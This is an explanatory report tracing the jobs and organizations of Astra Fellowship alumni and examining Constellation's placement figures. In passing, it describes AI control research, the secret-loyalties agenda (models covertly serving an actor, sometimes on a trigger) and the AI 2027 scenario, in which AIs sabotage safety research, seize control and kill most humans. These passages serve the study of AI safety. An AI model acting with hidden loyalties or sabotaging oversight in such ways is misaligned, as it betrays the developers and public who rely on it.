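# Where Astra Fellowship alumni went: AI labs, safety organizations, governments and new ventures

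## The fellowship and how it leads to a job

The Astra Fellowship is a paid, full-time research program in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. Fellows work for several months on a project under a senior researcher. Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs the program to move fellows into permanent jobs in the field or help them start their own organizations. Constellation reports on the program's main web page, *Astra Fellowship*, that over 80% of the first cohort (early 2024) now work full-time in AI safety.

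Constellation names seven of the employers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that established the study of AI control, meaning safeguards that would still work even if a model were acting against its developers. METR, called ARC Evals until late 2023, is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, independently of the companies that build them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that study and test advanced models. They were called the UK and US AI Safety Institutes until 2025, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* (2025), a job posting from August of that year, still uses the old names.

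Constellation lists four strategies for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. The first, which it calls mobilization, is "identifying and placing talent in high-impact roles across the field." The other three are helping founders launch organizations, helping existing organizations grow, and bringing people in the field together. Much of this happens at its Berkeley research center, which has more than 300 visitors a week.

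Some of the employers have close ties to Constellation. One is Redwood Research, where Constellation began as a program. Constellation became a separate nonprofit in 2023, when Redwood transferred the program to it along with about $4.3 million in funds and other assets, according to the tax data in Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has recommended grants of $3.2 million and $16.75 million for Constellation, and its *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* records another $617,000 for Astra participants. The program's 2026 page lists 13 Coefficient Giving staff among the 34 strategy and governance mentors and five Redwood staff among the 11 empirical research mentors.

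### Three cohorts

When Constellation announced Astra in 2023, it planned to bring around 20 people to Berkeley from January 8 to April 1, 2024, with some flexibility on dates. It paid for housing and travel and provided a stipend. The second cohort started on January 5, 2026. Its main program ended on March 31, and an extension ran to the end of June. The third cohort is still in the program, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, according to dates that Granted AI, a funding directory, copied from Constellation's page in the spring.

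The number of participants is unclear for all three. The closest figure is the plan for around 20, and Constellation does not state on its program pages how many came. (If 20 did, "over 80%" means at least 17 people.) The placement rate covers only the first cohort, whose fellows have had more than two and a half years to find work, whereas the second cohort's extension ended only five months ago.

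### Getting in

Selection for Astra looks a lot like hiring. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records the hours a blogger spent applying to each of several AI safety programs. For Astra's empirical track, which is for machine learning experiments, the written application took three hours and a standardized coding test took two. Applicants then had a research assessment, with five hours to take a topic, form hypotheses about it, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation.

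The host organizations, whose staff mentor the fellows, also assess applicants themselves. Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute sent yeedrag essay questions, which took seven hours. Google DeepMind instead held a half-hour interview, with a coding problem followed by questions about a research proposal from the application. The whole process took 17.5 hours and ended in an offer to work under Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind. This is one applicant's experience in one track, but it shows that prospective employers were examining candidates before the fellowship began.

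Constellation cut the number of streams to two for the third cohort. Its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists four application stages: an initial screening, a coding test with a referral check, work tests, and an interview. The strategy and governance stream has no coding test. Its mentors ask for work tests or writing samples and then an interview follows, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*.

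Both streams require at least two references, and Constellation encourages applicants to include one from its own network "when possible," which presumably helps people who already know somebody in the field. But Constellation says applicants need no prior experience in AI safety. For the empirical stream, it asks only for basic knowledge of the subject, although some mentors want more.

The strategy stream has a higher bar. In an April 2026 post about it, Constellation asked for prior engagement with AI safety and described three kinds of applicant: professionals with several years of full-time work in the field; junior researchers with little full-time experience, who may have just finished another AI safety fellowship; and mid-career people from policy, law, national security or similar areas who already had some meaningful exposure to AI safety. A full-time job in AI safety is hardly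 a career change for a fellow who has already spent several years in the field, which will matter if Constellation publishes a placement rate for the third cohort.

### The project and the job search

At the start of the program, host organizations pitch projects to the empirical fellows, who choose one with their mentors. Most strategy fellows also work on something close to a mentor's priorities. Constellation expects a small number to do independent research without a mentor, on topics such as preventing concentration of power, and says it sets a high bar for this. Fellows in both streams meet every week with a senior expert and with a research manager. They receive $8,400 a month, and empirical fellows can spend up to another $15,000 a month on computing. Most work in Berkeley, though fellows in the UK can use a second hub in London.

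Fellows get help with the job search while they are still doing research. Opportunities for Youth's *Constellation Astra Fellowship 2026* (2025) gives a timetable for the second cohort, with two weeks to choose a project, ten weeks of research, and one-to-one career coaching and recruiting support throughout. After week 12, fellows were to publish and present their results while Constellation helped them find a job or start something new. Those who had performed well could get an extension of up to three months. An extension probably helps with placement because it gives a fellow paid time to finish a paper or wait for an offer.

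For the third cohort, Constellation has a "talent mobilization team" to help fellows find full-time roles. Fellows who would rather start an organization can get advice on business operations, communications, hiring and fundraising, and Constellation now also mentions financial support. Two fellows from the first cohort had already co-founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Hosts are the most obvious employers, and Constellation writes on the main page that "many fellows are expected to join organizations that are participating in Astra." It offers to connect the others to openings elsewhere in its network. The quoted sentence dates from at least September 2025, when *Constellation Astra Fellowship 2026 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2025), a listing for the second cohort, reproduced it.

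For a host, the fellowship is a long trial period. The host's staff can test applicants before admission, then watch them work for three to six months on a problem the staff chose, while the fellowship pays the stipend. If the work is good, the host can make an offer knowing far more about the fellow than it would from an ordinary interview, and the fellow will have learned just as much about the host.

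Employers have also influenced what the program teaches. In its April 2026 post, Constellation wrote that the organizations it hosts consistently look for new hires with strong strategic thinking and high agency (roughly, taking charge of a problem without waiting for instructions). It added that even candidates from established AI safety programs often lack these traits at the level a full-time role requires. Constellation presented the strategy stream as one of its attempts to fill that gap.

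### Which fellows are Astra fellows

Constellation runs or supports several other programs at the same research center, and it is easy to mistake their alumni for Astra's.

The oldest related program is the Visiting Fellowship, which first ran as the Visiting Researcher Program alongside Astra's first cohort in January 2024. It is for people who already work full-time on AI safety. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, they continue their own work from the Berkeley center for three to six months. Constellation pays for their travel, housing and meals but provides no stipend. In its May 2025 call for applicants, Constellation described the program as a chance to work from its offices "as opposed to a mentorship program or a job."

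People do find jobs through the Visiting Fellowship. On Constellation's *Programs* page, Erik Jenner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research both credit it, and Mallen doubts that the job at Redwood would have come as soon without it. Neither mentions Astra. The page also has a testimonial from Gabe Wu of OpenAI, but Constellation identifies Wu only as a "program participant" and doesn't name the program. In its May 2025 call, Constellation says "dozens" of past participants went on to safety roles at METR, Redwood, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the two government institutes. These are the same seven employers as in the Astra claim, but the count covers all of Constellation's programs.

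The company fellowships are harder to distinguish from Astra because the work is so similar. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, people spend four months on safety research with funding and mentors from Anthropic. Constellation, which Anthropic calls its "official recruiting partner," handles the applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time.

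OpenAI (2026) announced a newer program, a pilot Safety Fellowship, in April. It offers OpenAI mentors and workspace at Constellation, and applicants can send questions to a Constellation email address. It has the same start date, end date and application deadline as Astra's third cohort. One research programs team at Constellation supports Astra and both company fellowships.

The programs share a list of mentors. On November 22, 2026, Astra's main page had an asterisk beside three of the 11 empirical mentors: Joe Benton of Anthropic, and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI. According to the note under the list, these mentors take part through their own organization's safety fellowship. They are the only mentors from a frontier lab among the 45 on the page.

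The labs were more directly involved in the second cohort. Constellation's call for applications named mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and yeedrag's offer to work with Google DeepMind came through Astra. In the third cohort, a fellow who works under Benton and then takes a job at Anthropic most likely came in as an Anthropic Fellow. That job should count as an Astra placement only if the fellow or Constellation has stated that the person was in Astra.

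## Fellows hired by research groups, AI companies and governments

Eight Astra fellows can be matched with jobs they took after the program. Constellation quotes three of them on the program's main page and names two more elsewhere on its site. The other three appear in the acknowledgments of a research paper. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who co-founded the AI Futures Project, bring the number of known placements to ten. Astra ran only once before 2026, so all ten must have been in the first cohort.

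### Research groups

Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team "immediately after the fellowship." He told Constellation that taking part "directly led" to the job. *Michael Chen*, a mentor profile published by MATS, another training program for AI safety researchers, describes his work at METR. He advised AI companies on how to assess, reduce and disclose catastrophic risks. He also helped with outside evaluations, including a review of one company's report on the risk of sabotage by AI agents.

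Before joining METR, Chen contributed to research on deception and hazardous knowledge in language models and worked on cloud infrastructure and AI applications at the payments company Stripe, according to METR's *Michael Chen* page. METR now lists him as former staff, but Constellation's page still has his old testimonial, in which he calls the METR post "my current role."

Aryan Bhatt also joined his mentor's organization, Redwood Research. He told Constellation that working with his mentor, Buck Shlegeris, "eventually led me to my role" there. Bhatt is now a senior member of Redwood's technical staff and leads its high-stakes control team, which works on safeguards for situations where a single harmful action by an AI could be catastrophic. He has also become an Astra mentor.

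Four of the eight fellows worked under Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Three of them, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and Jan Betley, were lead authors on *Connecting the Dots* (2024) and did the work as Astra fellows, according to its acknowledgments. Evans had the original idea and managed the project, while the fellows built the experiments. The fourth, Felix Binder, worked with Evans on a different paper.

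All four ended up with different employers. In a list of former mentees from about September 2025, Evans places Betley at Truthful AI itself and Choi at Transluce, a nonprofit lab that develops tools for understanding AI systems. Constellation's list of Astra mentors also gives Truthful AI as Betley's affiliation. Evans gives no job titles or start dates for Betley and Choi, so either could have done something else first. Treutlein and Binder went to AI companies.

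Evans uses Astra to find staff. While recruiting for the second cohort, Evans recommended the fellowship to people who wanted to join the team and wrote that the team expected to "convert some fellows to full-time positions." But of the four fellows in the first cohort, only Betley is on record as having stayed.

### Governments

Martín Soto is the only former fellow confirmed to have joined a national AI institute. By April 2025 he was a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, where he advised on safety protocols and discussed good practice with frontier labs and regulators, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's contributor profile, *Martin Soto* (2025).

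It is less clear how Soto came to join the UK institute. In his testimonial for Constellation, he credits Astra with "learning, knowledge and opportunities" but does not name his mentor or connect the fellowship to the job. Evans lists him as a mentee in 2024 and 2025, and the two researched AI self-awareness together before Soto joined the institute. That work may have begun during Astra or afterwards. Either way, the institute may not have been his first job after the program.

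Chen has since become AI Science Advisor to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services through the California Council on Science & Technology, a nonprofit that gives the state scientific advice. According to MATS, he advises the office's senior leaders on frontier AI, particularly serious safety incidents, cyber defense and the risks from AI systems that developers use internally. He also coordinates with officials responsible for AI across the state government. This is clearly AI safety work, and much of it continues what he did at METR, though Constellation's list of employers includes no state agency. Chen is also a part-time PhD student at Oxford.

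None of the eight went to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The only lead is a summer 2024 internship there, listed in an unofficial copy of Naomi Bashkansky's LinkedIn profile. Even if she confirmed it, it would not count as a placement, because Constellation's claim is about full-time work.

### AI companies

Treutlein is the clearest case of a fellow who went to a frontier lab. According to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, he has worked at Anthropic since 2024 on alignment stress-testing, which means looking for weaknesses in the methods meant to make the company's models safe. Before that he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Astra's first cohort finished in the spring of 2024, so any gap before he joined Anthropic was short.

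Anthropic did not host Treutlein, but one of its researchers, Ethan Perez, mentored another fellow in the same cohort. Treutlein's hiring therefore fits Constellation's expectation that many fellows will join participating organizations. He may have met people from Anthropic through Astra, but he had also trained in MATS in 2022, and neither he nor Anthropic has said which connection helped him get the job.

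Binder works at Meta, which is missing from Constellation's list of employers. According to MATS's *Felix Binder*, he is on the alignment team at Meta Superintelligence Labs and studies the psychology and character of AI models. He had a background in cognitive science and did the research for Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024) as an Astra fellow. Evans supervised the project, and Binder wrote the research proposal, ran all the major experiments and managed the research.

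On Constellation's programs page, Binder gives Astra and the Constellation community much of the credit for his move into AI safety, saying "I likely would not be where I am today" without them. Meta was probably not his first employer after the fellowship. His entry in The Org, a third-party business directory, dates the Meta job from August 2025, more than a year after the first cohort finished, and lists an earlier post as a research scientist at Scale AI.

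Bashkansky's career would connect Astra to OpenAI, if the copied profile is right. Icebreaker Labs, the site that hosts the copy, has her as an Astra research fellow in January and February 2024. Four more jobs follow, all of which started between May 2024 and January 2025:

| Dates | Employer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Intern |
| October to November 2024 | Anthropic | Auto alignment research trainer |
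| November 2024 to January 2025 | RAND, a policy research organization | Technology and security policy fellow |
| From January 2025 | OpenAI | Member of technical staff (resident) |

Bashkansky's job at OpenAI is well documented. CTech's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy* reports that she spent about 18 months there working on alignment and model safety. Only the copied profile links her to Astra, and the dates are odd because the first cohort was supposed to run until April. She could have left the program early or joined for only part of it.

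Ynet's *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text* reports that Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI on July 23, 2026 and started the next day as a founding researcher at Conduit, a startup trying to turn brain activity into text without surgery. She argues that this would help people direct AI instead of being replaced by it, but most people in the field would not call her new role an AI safety job. If she was an Astra fellow, she would have counted toward the placement rate in 2025 but probably would not now.

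None of these fellows went to Google DeepMind. Two people on Evans's list, Zac Kenton and David Abel, work there, but Evans mentored them in 2018 and 2016, years before Astra existed. The list includes many others who worked with Evans outside Astra. Lukas Berglund went to the US AI Safety Institute after working with Evans in 2023, and Minh Le and Alex Cloud went to Anthropic after working with Evans in 2025, when Astra had no cohort.

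This report does not count James Chua as an Astra placement. Evans mentored Chua in 2024, Chua now works at Truthful AI, and *Looking Inward* lists Chua as second author. But its acknowledgments mention an Open Philanthropy grant for Chua and an Astra Fellowship only for Binder.

### Constellation's own staff

Henry Sleight, who was an Astra fellow under Perez, now has a Special Projects role at Constellation, the organization that ran the fellowship. Before that, according to Constellation, he built up MATS's London program and worked closely with MATS mentors from Anthropic.

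Sleight moved to California for the Constellation job in 2025 and has written about managing research projects there, including several papers from the Anthropic Fellows Program. He helps other people do safety research, which is known as field-building. An experienced research manager can help many projects at once. The job counts as a placement, but it is weaker evidence of outside demand for Astra fellows because Constellation already knew him and was hiring for itself.

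Sleight also co-wrote *Looking Inward*, a paper on introspection, which Constellation says he worked on during Astra, but the acknowledgments identify only Binder as a fellow. Papers can confirm that somebody was in Astra, but a missing credit proves little, and other fellows may have co-written papers from 2024.

### The second cohort

The names and hosts of the second cohort's fellows are available, but no jobs have been confirmed yet. The fellows' profiles and testimonials date from before the extension ended in June 2026, so they describe only the fellowship.

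At least two fellows worked with Redwood Research. Gould, who started there in January 2026, has a PhD in mathematical physics from Oxford and had been a postdoctoral researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, working on simulations for automated air-traffic control. Caleb Biddulph, a former software engineer on Google's Gemini, worked on high-stakes control, the same area as Bhatt's team. Redwood had already hired Bhatt and could do the same with either of them.

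Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute mentored Patrick Leask, then a PhD student at Durham University who had spent four years as a software engineer. Harry Mayne worked with Evans and told Constellation that this was a chance to learn how to do empirical research and communicate it well. Yong Zheng-Xin, also a member of the cohort, praised the access to experienced researchers in a testimonial for Constellation but did not name a mentor. In April 2026 Constellation described Joe Kwon as a current fellow who was writing a research agenda on AI systems with secret loyalties.

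Andy Wang, who blogs as yeedrag, kept a record of applying to Astra. Wang was a student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and worked with Scott Emmons, whom Wang lists as "prev. Google DeepMind." Emmons was still at the company when Wang received the offer and seems to have left before Wang wrote the profile. A fellow who hopes to be hired by the host organization can lose that chance if the mentor leaves.

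Some of these fellows may also have a degree to finish. Wang and Leask were both enrolled at universities during Astra, and going back would be a reasonable next step that wouldn't count as a placement. They could still work in the field afterwards. Treutlein and Choi both had PhD fellowships when they worked on *Connecting the Dots*, and both now have research jobs.

### Confirmed placements

The table includes only people whose participation in Astra is confirmed by Constellation or by their own published work. It leaves out Bashkansky and the whole second cohort.

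| Type of employer | Fellow | Astra mentor or host | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | Michael Chen | METR | METR, policy team; now advises California's emergency services office |
| Research group | Aryan Bhatt | Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | Redwood Research; now leads the high-stakes control team |
| Research group | Jan Betley | Owain Evans | Truthful AI |
| Research group | Dami Choi | Owain Evans | Transluce |
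| Government | Martín Soto | Not named | UK AI Security Institute |
| AI company | Johannes Treutlein | Owain Evans | Anthropic, alignment stress-testing |
| AI company | Felix Binder | Owain Evans | Meta, alignment team |
| Field-building | Henry Sleight | Ethan Perez | Constellation, special projects |
| New organization | Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, as co-founders |

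METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each have a confirmed fellow, which accounts for four of the seven employers that Constellation lists. Bashkansky is the only name for OpenAI, and her internship is the only link to the US center. No fellow is named for Google DeepMind. Constellation introduces its list with "such as," so the list isn't meant to be complete. The table also includes Meta, Transluce, Truthful AI, the AI Futures Project and Constellation itself.

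If the first cohort had the planned 20 people, these ten make up half of it, and at least seven of the placements behind the 80% figure are still unaccounted for. The ten are not a random sample, because Constellation chose whom to quote and four are easy to trace through Evans's public list of mentees. The other fellows could have gone to a different mix of employers, with more at Google DeepMind or in government than the table suggests.

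## Organizations founded by alumni, and alumni who became mentors

Constellation hopes some fellows will start their own organizations. The only confirmed case is the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that forecasts how AI will develop. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, two fellows from the first cohort, helped found it with Daniel Kokotajlo, whom they had worked with in the program. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland and Dean began writing as fellows.

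### From fellowship project to nonprofit

Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI when Constellation advertised the first cohort in late 2023. A commenter on *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* recommended Astra over MATS to anyone interested in AI governance, because Astra had Kokotajlo and several other governance mentors while MATS had none that winter.

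Lifland and Dean told Constellation that they started working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra and that their scenario from the program eventually became *AI 2027*. They said they co-founded the AI Futures Project after Astra.

Lifland gives more detail in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. He wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had run the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, joined around the middle of that year, and the project took about nine more months. Dean, working part-time, produced its forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last one, to make them more engaging.

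Accounts of the founding differ slightly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that Kokotajlo founded the organization and introduces Lifland and Dean as members of the team. The AI Futures Project doesn't name its founders on its team page, but its first tax return, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces, supports the fellows' account. The organization, formed in 2024 as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc., reported five officers for that year: Kokotajlo as executive director, Jonas Vollmer as chief operating officer, and Lifland, Dean and Larsen as researchers.

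So Lifland and Dean were there from the first year, and it seems fair to call them co-founders. But they joined an organization led by their former mentor, and at least two other people were there just as early.

### *AI 2027* and what followed

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027. China steals its model, which intensifies the race between the two countries. OpenBrain uses its AIs to build better ones and within about a year reaches superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. By then there are signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

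AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the race continues, the AIs gain control of nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a happier ending with a longer slowdown but could not make the geopolitics seem realistic.

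The title of AI 2027 caused some confusion. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that can do essentially all human work, but their median dates, by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028.

The scenario has had millions of readers, reportedly including US Vice President JD Vance. Lifland said the attention was mostly positive and at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He was less happy with the alternative scenarios other people submitted, few of which were as exciting as the team had hoped. Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal found problems in the model behind the scenario's dates. The team corrected some of them, though Lifland rejects titotal's broader case against this kind of forecasting.

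The AI Futures Project has since also moved into policy advice. Its scenario *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a recommendation to US policymakers. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Larsen was the lead author, and Lifland and Dean were co-authors.

The team also updates its forecasts regularly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The team raised that to about 75% in July. By November, it thought that one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress, was ahead of the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has sped up to roughly double its past rate, with AI responsible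 for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

All the forecasters on the team now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

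### How much credit Astra can take

The idea predated the fellowship. Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, and had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Alexander describes *AI 2027* as the "promised sequel" to that forecast.

Lifland also had relevant experience already. He had worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and had learned to forecast AI partly by reviewing other people's work, including a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. When *AI 2027* came out, he ranked first in a forecasting program run by RAND. Given his interests, he might well have ended up working with Kokotajlo without Astra, though perhaps not that winter.

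The program probably made a bigger difference for Dean, who was a computer science student at Harvard. According to *Romeo Dean*, a profile from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, he spent six months as an Astra fellow developing forecasts about the AI chip industry, government intervention and international coordination, with an emphasis on security. He later worked on chips and security for *AI 2027*. After Astra he continued forecasting as a visiting fellow at Constellation, then became a fellow at the institute.

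Astra's clearest contribution was the introduction to Kokotajlo, which Lifland and Dean credit to the program. The program also made it easier to spend a few months on an unusual project. Constellation provided housing, an office, and lunch and dinner every day. Constellation also recommended the fellows to AI Safety Support, an Australian charity that gave each of them $15,000 for ten weeks of independent research. Most advisors often worked in the same office, so Lifland and Dean could probably get quick comments on a draft.

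But much of the work came later, from outside the fellowship. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, and he probably could not have led an independent organization if he had stayed. Larsen then worked on the scenario full-time. Alexander spent much less time on it than the others, but Lifland calls him "probably a very large contributor to the success." The authors also discarded their first complete version and rewrote it from scratch, so the Astra draft was an early step, though Lifland says many of its features survived.

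The AI Futures Project received $757,571 in contributions in 2024, far more than a fellowship could provide, and spent $226,188, according to its tax return. It now gets most of its funding from the grantmaker Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor.

Astra can reasonably be credited with helping to form the team and get the first draft written. It deserves much less credit for the scenario's popularity, which depended on another year of work and on Alexander's skill as a writer.

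### Other projects, and help for founders

No other fellow is known to have founded an organization after Astra. Constellation's call for the third cohort's strategy stream gives three examples of what earlier fellows have achieved, and the AI Futures Project is the only organization among them. The other two are briefing senior international officials and other stakeholders on how to verify what AI developers are doing, and putting trends in AI progress into context.

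The best-documented new research agenda is Joe Kwon's work in the second cohort on AI systems with secret loyalties. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. In a simple case, the model might take one fixed action when it sees a certain trigger, while in a harder case it would judge for itself when and how to help that actor. Kwon and his co-authors propose five lines of research, including building such models to study them and testing how well existing defenses work.

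Kwon posted the agenda on May 13, 2026 with nine co-authors. Three of them, Ryan Greenblatt, Owain Evans and Dave Banerjee, are on Astra's 2026 mentor list. Kokotajlo is also a co-author. Kwon had already written about secret loyalties in February, during the main part of the program.

The agenda has become a training project but not an organization. According to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, the two now mentor MATS fellows who build models with secret loyalties and test ways to detect them. Lamerton founded Formation Research, but nothing connects it to Astra. Kwon works on the research staff of Guidelight AI Standards and is the only member of the second cohort with a known job.

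Constellation has changed what it offers founders. The original Constellation Incubator hosted founders for four months and also accepted applications from people who wanted to start something but didn't yet have an idea. It gave participants a workspace, introductions to funders and a chance to meet potential co-founders. On its programs page, Constellation still describes an incubator with four months of funding and operational support.

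The newer program is the Founders Residency, whose first cohort is due to run from January 11 to July 2, 2027. Constellation plans to take three to six teams that have already decided what to build. Each team gets desks for up to four people, an adviser from Constellation's staff, hiring help, and introductions to funders. Constellation provides no funding or back-office support, takes no equity, and expects most teams to have money already. It can introduce teams that don't to funders that make grants of $250,000 or more.

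Constellation directs people to Astra if they are still exploring ideas, so a fellow could develop a project there and then apply to the residency with a plan and a co-founder. The AI Futures Project would have been a natural candidate in 2024, when it had a draft scenario and the start of a team. No fellow has completed both programs yet, because the residency has not begun.

### Alumni as mentors

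Four of the ten fellows with known placements are now Astra mentors. Constellation lists Lifland and Dean as 2026 mentors in the strategy and governance stream, and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research and Jan Betley of Truthful AI in the empirical stream. Each works at the same organization as the person who mentored them in Astra.

The AI Futures Project has four mentors on the list, more than many larger organizations. They are Lifland, Dean, Larsen and Lauren Mangla, the managing director, who used to work on membership and events at Constellation.

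Alumni who become mentors can considerably extend a small cohort's reach. Constellation doesn't publish how many fellows each mentor takes, but Evans had at least four in the first cohort. If each of the four alumni took only two per cohort, they would train 24 people over three cohorts, more than the roughly 20 fellows Constellation planned for the first. Some of those 24 could become mentors too.

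Alumni who become mentors also pass on ways of working. In its case for the residency, Constellation argues that people in a new field learn a lot from unwritten knowledge, which spreads mostly when they work near each other. Former fellows are well placed to teach this knowledge because they recently had to learn it themselves. Bhatt told Constellation that his mentor taught him "a lot about doing good research."

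The same process can narrow the range of views in the field. Mentors help choose their own fellows, and people are naturally more impressed by someone who reasons as they do. Lifland and Dean belong to a team whose forecasters all expect AI to overtake human researchers in 2027. An applicant who thinks this is decades away could find it harder to convince them, or might not apply to work with them. If the fellows they choose later become mentors too, people in the program could come to see the question as settled while outsiders still consider it open.

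Personal connections make this more likely. Constellation encourages applicants to include a reference from someone in the network, and each new alumnus is another person who can give one.

However, the four alumni are a small share of the 45 listed mentors, and Constellation also recruits from outside AI safety. Past fellows have come from cognitive science and mathematical physics. This suggests that recruitment may not be becoming narrower, but it is impossible to tell without figures on the applicants and fellows in each cohort, such as how many already knew someone in the Constellation network.

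## How much the placements show about the program's influence

Constellation has worded its claim about the first cohort in at least three ways. In August 2025, it wrote that over 80% had "transitioned to full-time roles at top AI safety organizations." In an April 2026 call for applicants, it wrote that 80% had "landed" full-time AI safety roles after Astra. On its 2026 program page, it writes that over 80% "are now working full-time in AI safety roles."

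These wordings measure different things. "Transitioned" suggests a change of career, so it shouldn't cover anyone who already worked full-time in the field. "Landed" requires only a new job after the program. Both would still include people who have since left, so rates based on them can only rise. "Are now working" describes a single moment, so that rate can fall when people leave, and it could include a fellow who went back to an old AI safety job. If Naomi Bashkansky was in the cohort, her old job at OpenAI would count under the first two wordings but not the third.

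The wordings also differ in which jobs they count. In 2025 Constellation described the employers as AI safety organizations, and its examples included OpenAI and DeepMind, whose main business is building AI. Read literally, this wording would include a fellow who went to OpenAI to make its models more capable. The two later versions refer to AI safety roles, which would exclude that fellow but include a safety researcher at the same company.

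Even then, some jobs are hard to classify. In a 2024 MATS alumni survey, three people chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" as their current work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic," which could have been counted as safety work under a looser definition.

### What 80% means in people

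In a cohort of the planned 20, "over 80%" means at least 17 people (85%), while exactly 80% means 16. The April figure could therefore differ from the other two because one person changed jobs, or only because of rounding, since 17 out of 21 is 81% and fits all three.

With so few people, the rate is a poor guide to how later cohorts will do. If we treat the 20 people as a sample of the kind of people Astra admits, 17 out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%. A second cohort with a rate of 70% would not be evidence that the program had got worse.

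Constellation makes its claim without giving the cohort's actual size, the date of the count, its definition of an AI safety role, or the number of fellows at each employer. It also doesn't explain how it counts fellows it could not reach. For example, if it traced 18 of 20 fellows and found 15 in AI safety jobs, it could report 83% of those traced or 75% of the cohort. Nobody can tell how many career changes the figure includes without knowing how many fellows already worked full-time in the field.

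Constellation writes on the program page that it now wants to place "even more people into the highest-impact roles." If 17 of 20 already have jobs, raising the placement rate could place only three more people from a cohort of that size. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger cohorts or better jobs, which a placement rate doesn't measure.

### Similar programs

Astra's rate is close to the one MATS reports, although the two programs count differently.

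| Program | Reported share | Out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, first cohort | Over 80% | Not given; around 20 planned | Full-time work in AI safety |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 respondents | Alignment or control work, including internships and independent research |
| MATS, call for summer 2026 | About 80% | Alumni; 446 fellows in all, but number counted not given | Working directly in AI safety or security |
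| Anthropic Fellows Program | Over 35% | Past cohorts; over 200 participants in all | Full-time safety work at Anthropic |

The 78% that MATS reported in its 2024 survey combines the 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research isn't a job with an employer, so under a definition closer to Astra's, the MATS figure would be at most 49%.

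Only 46% of the alumni MATS asked took part, and about 85 people did not. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. The real figure is presumably well inside that range, but people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

MATS makes the same point about its later alumni survey, which got 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025. It warns that respondents were mostly engaged or successful alumni, and it treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, which has the newest overall figures, MATS reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. If Astra's cohort had 20 people, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean would bring its share of co-founders to 10% as well, although they co-founded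 the same organization.

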